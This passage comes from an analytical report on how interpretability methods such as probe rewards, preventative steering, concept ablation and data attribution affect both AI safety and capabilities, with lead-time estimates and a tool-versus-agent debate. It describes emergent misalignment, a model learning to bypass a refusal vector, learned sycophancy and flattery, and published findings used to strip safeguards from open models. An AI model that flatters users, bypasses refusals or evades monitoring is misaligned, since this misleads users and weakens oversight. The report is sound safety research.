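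In about 3% of answers with the probes running, a mistaken intervention derailed the rest of the answer. Asked about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected one error, then said it had never heard of the case and kept retracting whatever it said next. The trained model also gave up true claims too easily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma defended it in 29% to 43% of cases, depending on the run. The trained model almost never did, unsurprisingly, since defending a claim never earned a reward. This spoils nearly one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure already includes these as new errors.

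Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so any mistake it makes consistently would not show up in these numbers. The team audited samples by hand, which helps, but the 58% fall would be more convincing if it held on other questions with a different grader.

### Why fewer hallucinations count as both

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it invents one. A system that withdraws the invented case protects the lawyer's client from a bad filing, which is a safety gain. It also saves the lawyer some checking and makes the chatbot worth more to a law firm, which is a capabilities gain. The developer cannot get one gain without the other, because both come from the same correction.

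The safety gain is limited because Gemma's hallucinations are mostly errors about details such as names and dates, and a probe that detects these errors may not detect deliberate lies.

The method matters more for capabilities than the improved Gemma does, because developers can in principle use it for any quality that a model's activations track and that takes a lot of effort to check from outside the model. Prasad and colleagues mention sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which is partly a safety problem, and needlessly long code, which is almost entirely a product-quality problem.

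### Intentional design

Goodfire presents the hallucination work as the first concrete demonstration of a larger programme, which its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, set out in early 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. Intentional design would let them steer the model during training. Interpretability tools would show what each example is about to teach the model, and developers would decide which lessons to keep.

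McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire split the update from one such text into features and found some besides arithmetic and pirate talk, including encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer might want only the arithmetic, and should be able to get it by saying in plain English that the model shouldn't talk like a pirate.

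McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from each update does not work, because the data still reward pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. The programme's guiding principle is therefore not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model to fit its training data. Features as Rewards follows this principle by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained can raise its reward only by writing different text, because changes to its own activations do not directly affect the reward.

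McGrath claims two main benefits for the approach. The first is learning more from less feedback, because a sentence of criticism carries more information than a single number. The second is aligning the training process itself. A language model with a written constitution might examine each update and select what the trained model should absorb. McGrath expects a "dramatically better return to scale" and argues that the approach is consistent with the bitter lesson, since it adds computation to training rather than building in human rules.

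That makes better capabilities an explicit aim of the programme. McGrath denies that Goodfire is trying to bring about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors, and says the company wants to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a published method for getting more out of each training example would be just as useful to a company with different plans.

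### Persona vectors and steering during training

McGrath names several earlier methods as inspirations, including preventative steering, which comes from work on persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can find one from just a plain-language description of the trait. The procedure computes a difference-of-averages direction, like Marks and Tegmark's for truth, and selects the layer where that direction steers the model most strongly.

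Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the model is less likely to learn the trait. Suppose the training examples contain a lot of flattery, and the model would have to shift its activations by (2, 0) to reproduce it. If the developers add (2, 0) themselves, the model can already match the flattering examples, so training should do little to move its weights in that direction. When the developers then remove the vector, the flattery should disappear too.

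The addition takes almost no compute, but it requires access to the activations in the middle of a training run, which may explain why few developers use it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that preventative steering is not commonly part of production post-training. In inoculation prompting, a simpler related method, developers put an instruction to misbehave in the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recommends this as more accessible because only the prompts have to change. However, in a small experiment described in *Conditional misalignment*, the prompts that best prevented bad behaviour also triggered it most strongly when they appeared again later.

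In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested a method similar to preventative steering. They rewrote 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B so that the answers showed an odd or unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Steering the model towards the trait during training substantially reduced the trait afterwards, as did inoculation prompts.

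Steering worked less well when the team used it to strengthen a behaviour. They wanted a model to refuse harmful requests more often, but the training data sometimes marked refusals as the worse answer. Steering the preferred answers made the trained model less responsive to the refusal vector, which suggests that the model had learned to bypass it. Adding the refusal vector to the rejected answers worked better, because the vector then accounted for the refusals that the data would otherwise have taught the model to avoid.

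The same tools can make a chatbot's manner more appealing. The team used a trait vector as part of the reward to make a model steadily more playful, and its benchmark performance fell slightly, roughly in proportion to the strength of the setting. The added playfulness may help a chatbot sell but does not make it safer.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, removes a direction where preventative steering adds one. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to control what a model learns beyond the task in front of it. For a concept direction v of length 1, ablation changes the activations h to:

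new h = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model keeps everything except the component along v, so it has to fit the fine-tuning data without using that concept.

One use of interpretability is to counter emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow and bad, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The model could learn to give this advice by becoming reckless about money or by becoming harmful in general. If developers block the model's internal directions associated with general harmfulness, it can more easily learn to be reckless only about money.

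Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the CAFT paper, explained this in a 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent usually takes the path of least resistance. An intervention therefore has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but if there is an acceptable alternative, it only has to make that alternative easier than breaking it. Nanda wrote that CAFT "seems to somewhat work". His argument is compatible with McGrath's warning about pirate talk, because in that case the data required the concept that the developer was trying to delete.

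*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a softer version. The method fine-tunes a model until it becomes misaligned, uses 44 test prompts to find features that changed, and steers those features up and down to see which ones cause the bad behaviour. It then repeats the fine-tuning from the start with a penalty on changing the selected features, which roughly doubles the amount of fine-tuning.

The main benefit of these methods is safety, but they also have commercial value. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents wants it to learn banking and nothing else, and will pay for that even if it isn't concerned about misalignment.

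### Tracing behaviour in Olmo to training examples

Developers can also apply interpretability to the training data without changing the training procedure. In September 2026 Ai2, the nonprofit that makes the open Olmo models, described how Goodfire had traced a safety problem in Olmo to individual training examples. Preference training, in which each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests.

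Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri had studied the same kind of problem in an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, for Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). After preference training, the model would agree to write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the request included a word limit. Without the word limit, it refused. To find the cause, they used these steps:

1. They collected 150 prompts that the model had refused before preference training and answered afterwards.
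2. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the earlier model and subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average of these differences is the behaviour vector.
3. For each of the 378,000 training examples, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
4. They ranked the examples by cosine similarity to the behaviour vector. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

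The top example, which scored 0.59, was a request for a comic trading card showing a real American football player in a crude situation. The preferred answer complied and the rejected one declined. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples and repeating the preference training cut harmful answers by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top examples cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics scores.

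Once the researchers had the behaviour vector, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing. A gradient-based method cost $320 and a language-model judge cost $500. Both reduced the behaviour less than the vector did when the researchers removed 30,000 examples, but more for the smallest removals. Those 30,000 examples are about 8% of the data, so the experiment doesn't show that any single example did much harm. The largest improvement, 84%, came from the cruder method of removing all the answers written by the four language models, out of twenty, that the probe ranked worst.

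Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find such problems before training, including ones nobody had thought to test for. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran it over Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3, and recorded which features were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Groups of these features should become more common after training.

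This prediction matched the actual changes in Llama-3.1-8B with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, but they revealed behaviors that an ordinary safety test would miss. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a model that learned to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, and another that learned to write enthusiastic stories about people passing gas in a pond and killing the fish.

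To correct the training, the team mainly changed the reward. In theory, preference training changes the probability of an answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

The reward is r, and β controls how far the model may move. Take two equally accurate answers with rewards of 2 and 3, where the extra point comes from flattery. With β at 1, training makes the flattering answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other as it was before. Reward shaping subtracts a probe's score s for the unwanted trait:

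new r = r − λs

If s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, setting λ to 1 gives both answers a reward of 2, which removes the incentive to flatter. Setting λ to 2 makes training discourage flattery. Reversing the sign in the formula strengthens a trait instead.

Bhalla and colleagues used this method to strengthen refusals in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the benchmark improvement from preference training. Narrow behaviours were harder to correct. Of the four they tried to correct, only inventing links to sensitive resources fell by a statistically significant amount, and it did not go away completely.

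These corrections made the models safer than ordinary preference training would have. They also made the benchmark gains easier to accept, because the gains came with a smaller loss of safety. Forecasting what a model will learn from a dataset can save a developer from training the model, finding a fault and training it again. Goodfire includes the method in Silico, a research platform it sells for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. The Olmo project depended on Ai2 publishing its data and intermediate models, but companies with closed models can do the same work privately with their own data.

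### How hard it is to add these methods to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. One reason Nanda's post gives for not worrying about the research is that it would be "such a massive pain" to build model internals into the highly optimised systems that train frontier models. Nanda expected companies to do so only for major gains and with serious political will, and would be very surprised to see it soon.

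A commenter asked why using a probe in training should be difficult. In reinforcement learning, a developer can run the model on an answer, apply a probe to the activations and include the result in the reward. Another reply estimated that the work would take "at most a few days" and said the risk to the rest of the system was very low, because a probe uses very little memory and computation. Commenters also discussed reward models, which companies have used for years and which often amount to a probe on a language model's last layer.

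Nanda partly agreed, saying that probe rewards would be "only fairly annoying". Developers would have to apply the probe while the model writes or run the finished text through the model again, which adds overhead. Nanda still thought that companies would resist any added complexity, because training runs are delicate and very expensive to break. Nanda also thought that retraining the probe periodically would be more awkward, but the commenter who had estimated a few days disagreed about that too.

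The commenters seem to be right about probe rewards. Goodfire's loop runs the text through a frozen copy of the model, much as Nanda describes, and the rewards cost a few thousand dollars. The team had some engineering trouble and gave up the asynchronous set-up its training recipe recommended, partly because of instability. A frontier run would be much larger, and a second pass through a much larger model would cost correspondingly more. But this is an ordinary engineering expense, and a company would pay it for a large enough improvement.

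Nanda's argument is stronger for preventative steering and CAFT, which alter a model's activations during training. Bhalla and colleagues found that methods working on the data or the training objective required the least change to standard infrastructure. Filtering a dataset doesn't change the training system, so a company could rank its examples with a probe, delete the worst and start its usual training run the same day.

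## How much one finding speeds up AI progress

A developer that can train the same model for less money will usually spend the savings on a better one. If an interpretability finding produces those savings, some level of capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would. The lead time is how much earlier, and a short formula gives a rough estimate of it. The formula doesn't depend on whether AI is a tool or an agent, so people with either view can agree on the number of days but still disagree about whether the earlier arrival is harmful.

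### From a saving to a lead time

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computation, through better architectures, data or training methods. If the computation needed falls r-fold a year, then after t years a developer needs 1/rᵗ of the original amount. A finding that saves a fraction g leaves 1 − g of it. Setting the two equal gives the time that ordinary progress would have taken to produce the same saving:

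lead time = ln(1/(1 − g)) / ln(r) years

A reasonable starting point for r is 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises when a developer adds computation without changing the recipe. It attributes the rest of the rise among leading models to algorithms, which gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year.

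With r at 6, a finding that saves 5% of the computation has a lead time of 0.0513/1.792, or 0.029 years, which is about 10 days. A finding that saves 20% has a lead time of about 45 days.

These lead times are probably too long, because developers also spend more on computation every year, which would get them to the same capability sooner. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, leading models gained 0.55 units a year in total, and algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3. Counting both sources cuts the lead times by nearly half, to about 6 and 25 days.

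### How fast algorithms are improving

The value of r is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from 1 to 50, mainly because extra computation helped some families more than others. (At r = 1 there is no ordinary progress to compare a finding with, so the formula doesn't work.) Ho and colleagues' central estimate was ninefold when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

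Experiments on small models give a much slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they can be multiplied to give a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

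| Yearly fall in computation needed | Lead time for a 5% saving | Lead time for a 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (from Patel and Han's small models) | 30 days | 129 days |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 10 days | 45 days |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, best algorithms) | 9 days | 37 days |
| 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, top of the range) | 5 days | 21 days |

In Patel and Han's split, discoveries about attention contribute to model recipes, which are the smaller part. Methods for choosing training examples, such as the ranking of Olmo's preference data, could contribute to the larger part, although Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less than small ones.

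The sixfold estimate is based on models released up to 2025 and may be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Since February 2026, the prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to early 2026. Larger training runs could explain some of that speedup, so it doesn't translate directly into a value of r. But if r had risen from 6 to 36, every lead time would halve.

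Faster progress makes a single finding matter less, even though Kaplan's point makes algorithmic findings more important as a group. A 5% saving moves a field ahead by fewer days when the field would have found another 5% by next week.

### Adoption and rediscovery

Leading developers ignore most published findings, so we multiply the lead time by the chance that they adopt this one. The chances in this table are illustrative, and r is 6.

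| Saving | Lead time if adopted | Expected lead time at a 10% chance | Expected lead time at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| 20% | 45 days | 5 days | 23 days |
| 50% | 141 days | 14 days | 71 days |

Better numbers would have to come from inside the companies, which have good commercial reasons not to share them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access for its study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so at least one leading developer thinks its rivals would use what they read.

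The same arithmetic works when a finding contributed only part of an improvement. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency for Kimi K3, which corresponds to about six months of ordinary progress at r = 6. If interpretability gets a twentieth of the credit, its share is about nine days. The twentieth is a guess, and a fairly generous one given how indirect the connection was.

A lead also ends once somebody else would have found the same thing. Suppose a team publishes a 20% saving in January, developers adopt it at once, and another team would otherwise have discovered it in September. A model due in mid-June can then arrive around the start of May, but one due the following December still arrives in December, because developers would have had the saving by then anyway. If the other team was only three weeks behind, the finding can't bring anything forward by more than three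 weeks.

The time to rediscovery will vary, but there are some hints that large advantages don't last. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading developers were probably only a few months apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written much the same about US companies, adding that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). This is weak evidence about any particular finding, since companies can keep pace with one another using different ideas. The case for quick rediscovery is stronger for some findings, as with H3, whose recall test had been in print since 2016.

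### Comparison with Anthropic's training delay

Amodei's passage was about Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

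The six-week delay (42 days) is close to the lead time from a 20% saving. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly low.

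A 20% saving does not necessarily outweigh the delay fifteen times over, because the delay holds up one stage of work at one company, while the 45 days assume that the saving makes training cheaper for every leading developer. A 5% saving with a one-in-four chance of adoption (again an illustrative figure) has an expected lead time of 2.6 days, about the same as the modelled effect of the delay. If both numbers are roughly right, one modest finding that probably won't be used could still, on average, offset a precaution that Anthropic regarded as costly.

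The same forecasters expect a different precaution to have a much larger effect. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for capabilities research. Lifland writes that keeping this up throughout an AI takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

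A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week pretraining delay because it recurs with every new model and slows down the research itself. Speedups presumably work the same way. An interpretability finding that makes one training run cheaper has a one-time effect, so it may bring dangerous capabilities forward by less than the formula gives. A finding that makes models better at AI research could bring those capabilities forward by more.

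### Measuring spillover with paired scores

All of these calculations assume a value for g, but researchers can measure it. They would train two models that differ only in whether they use the new method, then test both for general capability and safety. If the model with the new method is more capable, they would reduce its computation until the two models were equally capable. If it then needs 95 units of computation and the other needs 100, g is 5%.

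Researchers already measure how much individual findings contribute to AI capabilities. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed established improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each increased training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

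The safety half is harder to interpret, because many safety scores rise whenever a model gets more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

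| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

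About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The exact correlations apply to 2024 models, but a developer could still raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and describe the result as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues compared different models with one another, so their study doesn't measure what any particular method does. They also left out research on transparency, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Still, their approach supplies a baseline for a paired test. Suppose a method adds 10 points on a truthfulness test and 3 points of capability, and among ordinary models each point of capability comes with 2 points of truthfulness. Then capability alone could explain 6 of the 10 points, and the other 4 are the part that the developer wouldn't have got from a generally better model. (The numbers are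 invented.)

The result depends heavily on which tests go into the capability score. If MMLU were the only test, Goodfire's work on hallucinations would count as a safety gain with a small loss of capability, even though the improved chatbot and the training method both have commercial value.

### Effects that paired scores miss

A paired test compares models as they are now, so it can miss findings that take years to have an effect. It couldn't have scored the induction heads paper when it came out in 2022, because the paper didn't propose a better model to test. Whatever influence the paper had came through the experiments other people chose to run.

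Small-scale tests can also mismeasure a gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, at reaching an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. A formula that counts savings at a fixed level of capability leaves out this benefit, so it would undervalue something like gated attention, which made training more stable.

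The largest omission is probably the rare finding with a very large effect, so a typical finding is a poor guide to the total. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. They extrapolate the move to transformers to a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023 models. At r = 6, that gain equals about 3.3 years of progress. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a finding that big adds 1.2 days to the expected lead time, more than a 5% saving with a 10% chance of adoption. No interpretability finding has come close to this, but the field is young, and its value for safety and for capabilities may rise together.

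For ordinary findings, the error is instead an overestimate. Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the improvements they had tested, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Ten findings that each save 5%, or 10 days, are likely to save less than 100 days together.

Publishing also changes who works on what. A striking interpretability paper may attract a student who would otherwise have joined a team building larger models, or a student may learn from it and later join such a team. It's hard to say which happens more often, and no benchmark measures it.

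AI systems are taking over some of the work of turning papers into products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A system that can read a new paper and test its idea overnight makes adoption faster and more likely, including for ideas that no engineer had time to try. It also makes rediscovery faster and raises r, both of which shorten the lead. The net effect could go either way, but the slow and patchy adoption of past findings is becoming a less reliable guide to how quickly and widely new ones will be adopted. Rediscovery may not erase the whole lead, because a model that arrives three weeks early can be used in those weeks to help build the next one.

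## The cost if AI systems are tools

On the tool view, a finding that makes AI models cheaper or better does little harm by itself, because the harm from AI depends mainly on where people use it and how well they supervise it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

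Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Unlike people who fear superintelligence, they don't think very capable systems must also become very powerful. They think people can limit a system's power by restricting what it has access to, auditing it before and during use, monitoring it for unexpected behaviour, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Engineers already use most of these methods in other fields. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that controlling AI without first solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

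### Faster models and more reliable ones

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Capabilities spillover mostly speeds up invention. Their main historical comparison is the electrification of factories, where productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers.

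The lead time from a typical interpretability finding is tiny compared with delays of that length. A 5% saving in training computation equals about 10 days of algorithmic progress at the central estimate. If hospitals then take ten years to adopt the resulting model, neither the patients it helps nor those it harms will notice that it arrived 10 days earlier. So on the tool view, the benefit of a pure speedup looks small as well as the harm, though the view's supporters mention the small benefit less often.

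Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to AI systems that improve themselves. They say in their *guide* that better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. The concession matters a lot for spillover because a finding that makes models better at AI research is the kind most likely to bring dangerous capabilities forward by more than a few days.

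Reliability should matter more than speed. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical models that were decades old, and none used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex and unintelligible model will fail. An interpretability method that made such failures easier to foresee could therefore bring some uses forward by years. On the tool view that is mostly good, though the difficulty of understanding these models has also kept many untested ones from being used on patients and defendants.

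### The sepsis tool

Their clearest example of a failure that interpretability might prevent is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in internal tests by Epic, which makes software for hospitals. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do to treat sepsis. Suppose the old records contain 100 patients with sepsis, and 80 of them have a prescription on file. A model that looks only at prescriptions will find 80 of the 100. On the ward, though, it has to raise the alarm before the doctor acts. At that point the prescription field is still empty for all 100 patients, and the model finds none of them. (These numbers are invented, and the real tool used other inputs as well.)

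A method that showed how much each input contributed to the score would have ranked antibiotics near the top, and a doctor would have recognised that they were given because of the diagnosis. This is useful even if nobody suspects the model of hidden goals. Narayanan and Kapoor had no doubt that interpretability and auditing would get much better at catching such mistakes, but in 2025 they wrote that "we are not there yet".

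The example is a little too easy, because a careful reader of the list of inputs could have spotted the problem without special tools. A language model has no such list, so if it relies on something that will be missing or mean something different once the model is deployed, researchers need probes or similar methods to find the evidence in its activations.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares debugging language models with debugging ordinary software, where engineers get an error message and a record of what the program was doing when it failed. When a language model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it on different data and hope that fixes the problem. Goodfire's example is the April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users and encourage rash decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off, but they couldn't trace that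 feeling to a specific change in the model, and OpenAI released the update. Goodfire, which sells debugging tools for models, thinks good ones might have let the testers find the cause.

### Potts's case for improving models

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the linguist Christopher Potts draws a less favourable conclusion about interpretability from the same incident. He points out that OpenAI noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before a conversation). As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit or set of activations. Potts wrote that interpretability still had no success story of making AI safer. Goodfire's work on Olmo, which traced a safety problem to particular training examples,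 came a year later and is closer to what Potts was asking for.

Potts nevertheless calls interpretability critical for AI, and argues that researchers should look for methods with a clear path from analysis to a better model. Potts reasons that deep theories of cause and effect eventually help in any kind of engineering, so an AI developer who dismisses them makes the same mistake as a structural engineer who sees no need for models of wind shear.

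An insight into how a model works can produce a method that scales, so the bitter lesson that computation beats human design doesn't count against such insights. Potts answers this objection with the history of positional encodings, which give a transformer the position of each token in a text. Early versions gave every position its own fixed code. Researchers studied how models used these codes, found their limits, and devised schemes that work for much longer texts. Scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough, and the new ones don't build any human knowledge of language into the model.

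Potts's other examples are more mixed. In two of them, H3 and the research on attention sinks, the interpretability findings contributed less than a short summary suggests. Potts also counts free-form, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, a definition so broad that almost any successful engineering will support Potts's case.

In this report's terms, Potts recommends deliberate capabilities spillover. Potts lists a better state space model among the field's achievements and wishes there were more like it, while someone who fears dangerous agents would count it against interpretability research. Goodfire's Features as Rewards, which trained a model to make fewer false claims, would count as the same kind of success. Potts also advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

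But Potts wouldn't trust interpretability to certify a model yet. Asked to assess the risk of a particular deployment with a livelihood and reputation at stake, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. Interpretability would support that testing and would be a long-term investment for when the testing stops working.

### Misuse, misplaced trust and hasty deployment

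Published interpretability findings have helped people strip the safeguards from open models. Someone who thinks AI will never be more than a tool, with no hidden goals, still has to count this as a harm, because misuse by people is one of the main risks in that view.

Narayanan and Kapoor would consider this cost fairly small. They already see a model's refusals as a weak defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked for a persuasive email, for example, can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work regardless of who wrote the message. More capable models also help defenders, for instance by finding bugs in open-source software before attackers do, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor favour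 keeping powerful AI widely available.

That answer is persuasive for phishing, where defenders can survive many failures and learn from them, but weaker where one successful attack could be catastrophic. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic danger, and one that doesn't depend on AI acting on its own. A model would only have to reduce the expertise that an attacker needs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on controls over dangerous materials and equipment. Those controls are worth having, but while they have gaps, a model safeguard that stops only some attackers is still useful. A finding that mainly helps people remove safeguards therefore seems worse, even on the tool view, than one that makes every model 5% cheaper to train.

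Misplaced trust is a harm particular to interpretability. If Epic had supplied its sepsis tool with a chart of the reasons for each alert, and the chart had shown temperature and heart rate but left out antibiotics, doctors would have trusted the tool more even though it was no better. There are many ways to make this kind of error with language models. For example, a company that had tested a truth probe only on simple sentences could sell it as a lie detector without noticing that it fails on negated ones.

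A method that works can cause the same trouble. Goodfire's method reduced hallucinations by 58% but still left about seven false claims in each long answer. A lawyer who hears that the system checks itself may stop looking up its citations, and could then file more errors than before.

Companies also release products before they understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers evidently hadn't expected, and a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Better interpretability tools would help developers find such faults. But they would also give impatient managers a new reason to skip other tests, since inspecting a model's internals may be less thorough than it sounds.

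### Gwern's argument about tools and agents

The tool view has a deeper problem if tools become agents. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more useful than tools because they can act on their conclusions without waiting for a person's approval. A trading firm whose staff confirm every order will lose to one whose software trades on its own. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose actions can apply the same skill to its own work, such as deciding which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up.

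Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the economic argument. They say that if a person has to approve every decision, the person will usually end up approving decisions without checking them, or a less safe competitor will win. They call letting AI complete larger tasks from start to finish an "ever-present temptation". But they expect the risks to restrain companies, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They also see room for a middle option, in which monitoring systems call in a person when something looks wrong.

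Interpretability could weaken that restraint by making AI more reliable. Suppose a company uses an agent for 1,000 jobs a week, each with 20 steps, and any mistake ruins the job. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of the jobs correctly (0.99²⁰) and ruins about 182. Staff review every job and catch 95% of the failures, so about 9 reach customers. A new training method then raises the success rate per step to 99.9%. Only about 20 jobs go wrong, so the company decides that the reviewers aren't worth their wages. All 20 failures now reach customers, more than twice as many as when the agent was less reliable.

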